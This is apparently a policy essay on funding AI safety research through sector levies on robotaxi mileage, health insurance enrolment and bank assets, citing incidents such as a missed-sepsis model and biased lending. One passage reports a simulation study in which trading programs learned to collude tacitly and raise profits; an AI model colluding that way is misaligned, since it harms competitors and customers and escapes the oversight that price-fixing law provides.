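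Councillors in Portland, Oregon have discussed per-mile charges and fees for retraining drivers, according to OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026). But BikePortland's *A showdown looms over robotaxis on Portland streets* (2026) describes a state bill that would stop Oregon's cities from imposing taxes or fees only on driverless vehicles. Under that bill, a local research levy would have to cover ordinary taxis too, which would make little sense. California, by contrast, passed a law in 2018 that let San Francisco tax driverless rides, according to Fisher Phillips' *Rise of the Robot Tax* (2018).

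A safety levy is better charged by the mile than by the trip, because a car with no rider can still hit someone. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Operators already track and report their mileage, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, which argues for a mileage fee to maintain roads. It estimates that petrol SUVs covering the same distance would have paid about four cents a mile in fuel taxes. A levy of one cent a mile would come to about eight cents per ride on Waymo's California figures.

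A charge of one cent a mile would raise only about $2m a year so far, not counting Waymo's newer cities or other operators. Waymo's total was 96 million miles in June 2025, according to EVMagz, so its cars drove about 175 million miles in the following year. The pace has since risen. Waymo (2026) reported that the total passed 220 million at the end of March 2026, which makes the latest quarter about 51 million miles, or some 205 million a year.

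That is close to what the rule for sizing a sector budget gives. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles implies about 137 such crashes a year at the current pace, regardless of fault. If each crash costs $150,000 on average, the total is about $21m, and with a responsiveness of 0.1 the best budget is about $2m. Adding a one-in-50 yearly chance of a fleet-wide software failure that costs $500m would raise the budget by another $1m. Both costs are assumptions, but a fleet-wide failure is plausible because each of Waymo's recalls covered every car it had.

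The levy should start above that level. Claims Journal links to a report that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, about four and a half times its current fleet. If each car keeps driving as far as it does today, one cent a mile from the larger fleet would raise about $9m. Research takes years, so the budget should be based on the fleet expected when the results arrive.

Operators should therefore start paying one cent a mile now, with a combined minimum of $5m a year. NHTSA could match the money, as the government does at the Health Effects Institute, and an independent board should choose the projects. Operators should also have to give researchers the logs of any incident that leads to a recall.

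Collecting the charge nationally would need a new law. According to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026), powers over driverless cars are split between federal, state and local governments, and Congress had not passed a law to clarify them by July 2026. California could start alone, since operators already report their mileage to its Public Utilities Commission. If mileage continued at the latest quarter's rate, California's share would be about $1.3m a year.

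The clearest sign of failure would be a recurring fault, such as cars committing a particular violation as often per mile a year after a recall as before it. That would mean either the research isn't producing useful tests or the operators aren't using them.

### AI tools in hospitals

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Hospitals also use software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias.

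Skipping that check can put patients at risk. The medical records company Epic sold hundreds of hospitals a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on more than 27,000 patients at a Michigan hospital, it missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so some of its warnings came when doctors already suspected sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

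*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 authorised devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures include only faults that someone noticed. If a scan-reading tool and a doctor both miss a tumour, the patient may find out years later and have no reason to suspect the software.

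Even AI tools that work well may do harm if the doctors who use them lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of procedures before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes could explain some of the fall. A developer has little reason to study whether its customers' skills fade, and a hospital that relies on the tool might not notice until the tool stopped working.

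Research for this sector should therefore cover how tools perform on new groups of patients, how doctors change when they use them, and how accuracy drifts once a tool is in service. Drift matters more now that the FDA lets companies agree a plan for future updates when they apply, then change the software without a fresh application. Patients get improvements sooner, but the evidence from before approval may apply to a version nobody uses any more.

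Public money already supports some of this work. The National Institutes of Health committed $130m over four years from 2022 to Bridge2AI, a programme that builds data sets for medical AI. ARPA-H, a newer federal agency, runs PRECISE-AI, which aims to detect when a clinical tool has become less accurate and correct it. Both programmes depend on federal budgets, so they could lose their funding as coronavirus research did after SARS.

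### Why device fees are a poor source of research money

Device makers already pay the FDA fees that could fund some research. In the year to September 2026, the standard fee was $26,067 for the usual kind of application, in which a company shows that its device is similar to one already on sale. Small companies pay a quarter of that. The law lets the FDA spend the fees on reviewing devices and on closely related work, including test methods for those reviews. The money could pay for developing a better way to test scan-reading software, but probably not for a three-year study of how hospitals use it.

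A surcharge would also raise too little. If the FDA authorises roughly 250 AI devices a year and every applicant pays the full fee, fees total about $6.5m, and a 10% surcharge would raise $650,000. Raising $20m would take an extra $80,000 from each applicant, bringing the total charge to about four times the present fee. A startup would have to pay this before earning anything from the device.

A yearly charge on devices already in use would fit better, because monitoring has to continue for as long as hospitals use a tool. Raising $20m from 1,200 devices would take about $16,700 per device. But this charge would miss a lot of hospital AI, because software that drafts a doctor's notes, or gives advice whose basis the doctor can check, can fall outside the FDA's device rules.

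The fee law expires in September 2027, which gives Congress a chance to let the FDA spend more on monitoring devices after approval. But the FDA negotiates the fees with the industry every five years, and companies are unlikely to volunteer for a programme that would mainly produce evidence against their devices.

### Twenty-five cents a person

Insurers and employers are a better source, since they already pay the yearly fee that funds the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI). Employer plans cover about 150 million people under 65, so a charge of 25 cents a person would raise $37.5m a year. Extending the charge to everyone with health insurance, roughly 310 million people in 2024, would raise about $78m if the government paid for those on public programmes such as Medicare.

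The $37.5m would cover the $20m triage programme from the earlier example and leave $17.5m for scan-reading, sepsis warnings and note-taking software. It would be slightly more than Bridge2AI received per year. Insurers would pass most of the cost on through premiums, but a family of four would pay at most a dollar a year.

Charging per person means that a low-paid worker pays as much as a surgeon. That hardly matters at this rate, but it is a reason not to raise the charge enough to fund everything AI researchers would like to do. The companies that make the tools also pay nothing under this charge. Device makers should pay for the test methods that the FDA uses in its reviews, and for supplying researchers with records of what their software recommended.

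The money should arrive in stages. The first stage should pay for baseline records from hospitals that have not yet adopted a tool, because nobody can collect them once every hospital has one. PCORI, which already funds similar studies, could run the grants. Participating hospitals should get help testing tools on their own patients, because small hospitals rarely employ anyone who can do it.

The share of hospitals that check the accuracy of their predictive models locally would show whether the scheme was failing. In the survey by Nong and colleagues, 61% of the hospitals that used such models had done so. If that share has barely moved after three years of funding, the research isn't reaching the people who buy the tools. The number of reported injuries would be a worse measure, because better monitoring should make it rise at first.

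### Credit, fraud and trading

Three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI in 2024, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Nearly half said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because they had bought it from someone else. When firms named their model suppliers, the three largest accounted for 44% of the answers, up from 18% two years earlier.

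Credit models have produced some of the clearest legal cases. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5m to settle claims about its AI lending model. According to the state, the model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and the company had not tested the model for unfair results. Earnest could see that the input predicted defaults, but using it meant judging applicants partly by how other students from their college had repaid.

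Fraud systems harm honest customers mostly by blocking their payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments will block 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones in every million. About 92% of the payments it blocks are therefore honest. A bank can see from its accounts how much fraud it prevents, but it sees much less of what happens to a customer whose rent payment is blocked.

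Automated trading can lose money faster than anyone can step in. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440m in 45 minutes because of faulty code. Unlike that ordinary software, newer systems can develop harmful behaviour that no programmer wrote. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put trading programs that learn by trial and error into a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised profits for all of them. They did this without any agreement between people, which current law requires to establish price-fixing.

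### When many firms use the same model

Shared research is most needed on the risk that many firms will rely on the same model. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 2% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject only eight good applicants in a million. If they use the same model, and so make the same mistakes, they will all reject the same 20,000 in a million, and those people will be unable to borrow elsewhere. Real lenders' mistakes are never completely unrelated, so the true gap is smaller, but no lender can detect it from its own records alone.

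The same thing could happen in markets if many funds follow models that react to a shock by selling the same assets. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers and said authorities lacked the data to monitor it. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a wait-and-see approach and called for AI-specific stress tests.

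Singapore has gone further than most countries in bringing banks and supervisors together. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, started Project MindForge in 2023 with banks and technology companies, including Google Cloud and Microsoft. About two dozen banks, insurers and investment firms later worked on a handbook about managing AI risks, alongside the authority's proposed guidelines.

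MindForge is useful because firms share problems with each other and with their supervisor before something fails. But its members mainly contribute staff and experience and produce guidance on good practice, so it doesn't replace a fund that can pay a university for three years to study what happens when 20 banks' models make the same mistake. The members could help such a fund choose its questions, since they know where existing methods fall short.

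In the United States, the Office of Financial Research would be the natural place for AI alignment research in finance, but its research budget is shrinking. Banks do most of the other research themselves and have little reason to publish it.

### One dollar per million

The large financial firms that pay for the Office of Financial Research held $21.3tn of assets in 2026. An annual charge of $1 per $1m of assets would raise $21.3m, about two and a half times what the office expects to spend on research in 2027. A bank with $1tn of assets would pay $1m a year. The best budget in the earlier example of shared credit models was between $16m and $25m, so this charge would raise about the right amount.

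Assets are an imperfect base for a levy because some of the riskiest users have few. Earnest would pay nothing, and neither would a small trading firm that could disrupt a market in minutes. To cover such firms, state regulators could add a modest charge to the licences of non-bank lenders, and market regulators could do the same for firms that trade by algorithm.

A spending mandate is enough for finding faults within one firm, which has its own reasons to look for them and the records it needs. Supervisors should require each lender to test its own models and report the results. The levy should pay only for questions that no firm can answer alone. The Treasury already has a way to collect the levy, but a separate board should award the money as grants, because the office's own budget has proved vulnerable to cuts.

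The levy should start before any shared failure, just as the EU started building its bank resolution fund before the next banking crisis. The fund should first map which large banks use which models, and for what. Supervisors can demand this information, although banks will want them to keep it confidential. If the fund cannot determine within two years how many of the largest banks would be affected by a fault in the most widely used model, it is failing, even if it has published many papers.

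### Which industries could pay for more

| Industry | Charge | Base | Yearly yield | Charge needed to raise $20m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road transport | 1 cent per driverless mile | About 205 million miles | $2m | 10 cents |
| Health care | 25 cents per insured person | About 150 million people under 65 with employer cover | $37.5m | 13 cents |
| Finance | $1 per $1m of assets | $21.3tn | $21.3m | 94 cents |

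A mileage levy on robotaxis can't yet fund more than research for their own sector. Raising $20m would take about 10 cents a mile, which is more than the reduced charge in the Washington bill. The rate would be that high because there are so few driverless miles, though Alphabet could easily afford $20m. If legislators want more from Alphabet, they should charge it as a developer of general-purpose AI and use the mileage levy only for road research.

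Health care could raise more than it needs, since a charge of 50 cents per person would bring in $75m a year from employer cover alone. But people who buy health insurance have no special duty to fund research on AI in general, and they already pay for some of it when developers pass on the cost of their own levy. Any surplus should be used to lower the charge or to fund research on patient groups too small for anyone else to study.

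Finance has the best case for funding research beyond its own sector. US banks earned about $268bn in 2024, so $100m a year would take less than 0.04% of their profits. They also have a direct interest in multi-agent safety, which developers neglect, because many AI systems interact at high speed in markets. At two dollars per million, the levy would raise $42.6m, leaving roughly $18m to $27m after paying for the sector's own programme.

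That surplus would be several times what the AI Safety Fund spent on its last round of grants. In return, banks could reasonably ask for some seats, though not a majority, on the board that chooses multi-agent projects, and for a lower charge if developers later start paying for the same work.
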